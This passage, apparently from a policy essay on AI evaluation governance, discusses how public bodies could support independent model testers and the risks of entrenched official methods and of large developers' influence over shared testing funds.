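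Public bodies can also do things for private testers that the testers cannot easily do themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on the testers' behalf and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. Both measures would help small firms enter the market. The researchers expect such support to be useful for two to four years, after which governments could concentrate on oversight.

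This division leaves open who owns the results. Governments that fund several groups could require them to share software and scoring rules, which are wasteful to duplicate, but let each group keep its own test items.

### Poor official methods and powerful members

Public money can keep a poor method in use. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that overconfident official guidance could discourage testers from experimenting. The fund that Tech Policy Press proposes would list approved evaluation methods, which could change over time. Developers of a new method could then need money to show that it works, but be unable to get the money until the method is approved. Free software can have a similar effect, because a firm with a slightly better product may be unable to charge for it. If most testers used Inspect and it discarded models' reasoning, as ARC Prize's software did, many scores would be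 too low.

Open code makes such a fault easier to find than it would be in a dominant private product. Funders can also make approvals expire unless renewed, and set aside part of each budget for methods not on the list. This means paying for some duplication and some failures, which is probably worth the cost while nobody knows which methods predict real harm.

The influence of large developers may be harder to limit, because a shared body needs their knowledge as well as their money. ARC Prize needed OpenAI's engineers to diagnose the fault in its setup. In the UK, techUK leads the industry advisory group of the government-backed assurance consortium, while BCS chairs the consortium. An advisory role for industry is reasonable, but companies should not be able to veto a test or delay its results.

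The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. This could happen without any company suppressing a test. If every large member of a shared fund expected to do badly on a test of how chatbots treat vulnerable users, perhaps none would propose one. The fund could reserve part of its money for tests chosen by hospitals, consumer groups and others who rely on the results, and publish a list of the proposals it rejected.

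Tax funding would remove the threat of a member withdrawing its fees. But a public institute that tests unreleased models by voluntary agreement still needs developers' cooperation, so it may hesitate to offend them. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than a larger budget would.
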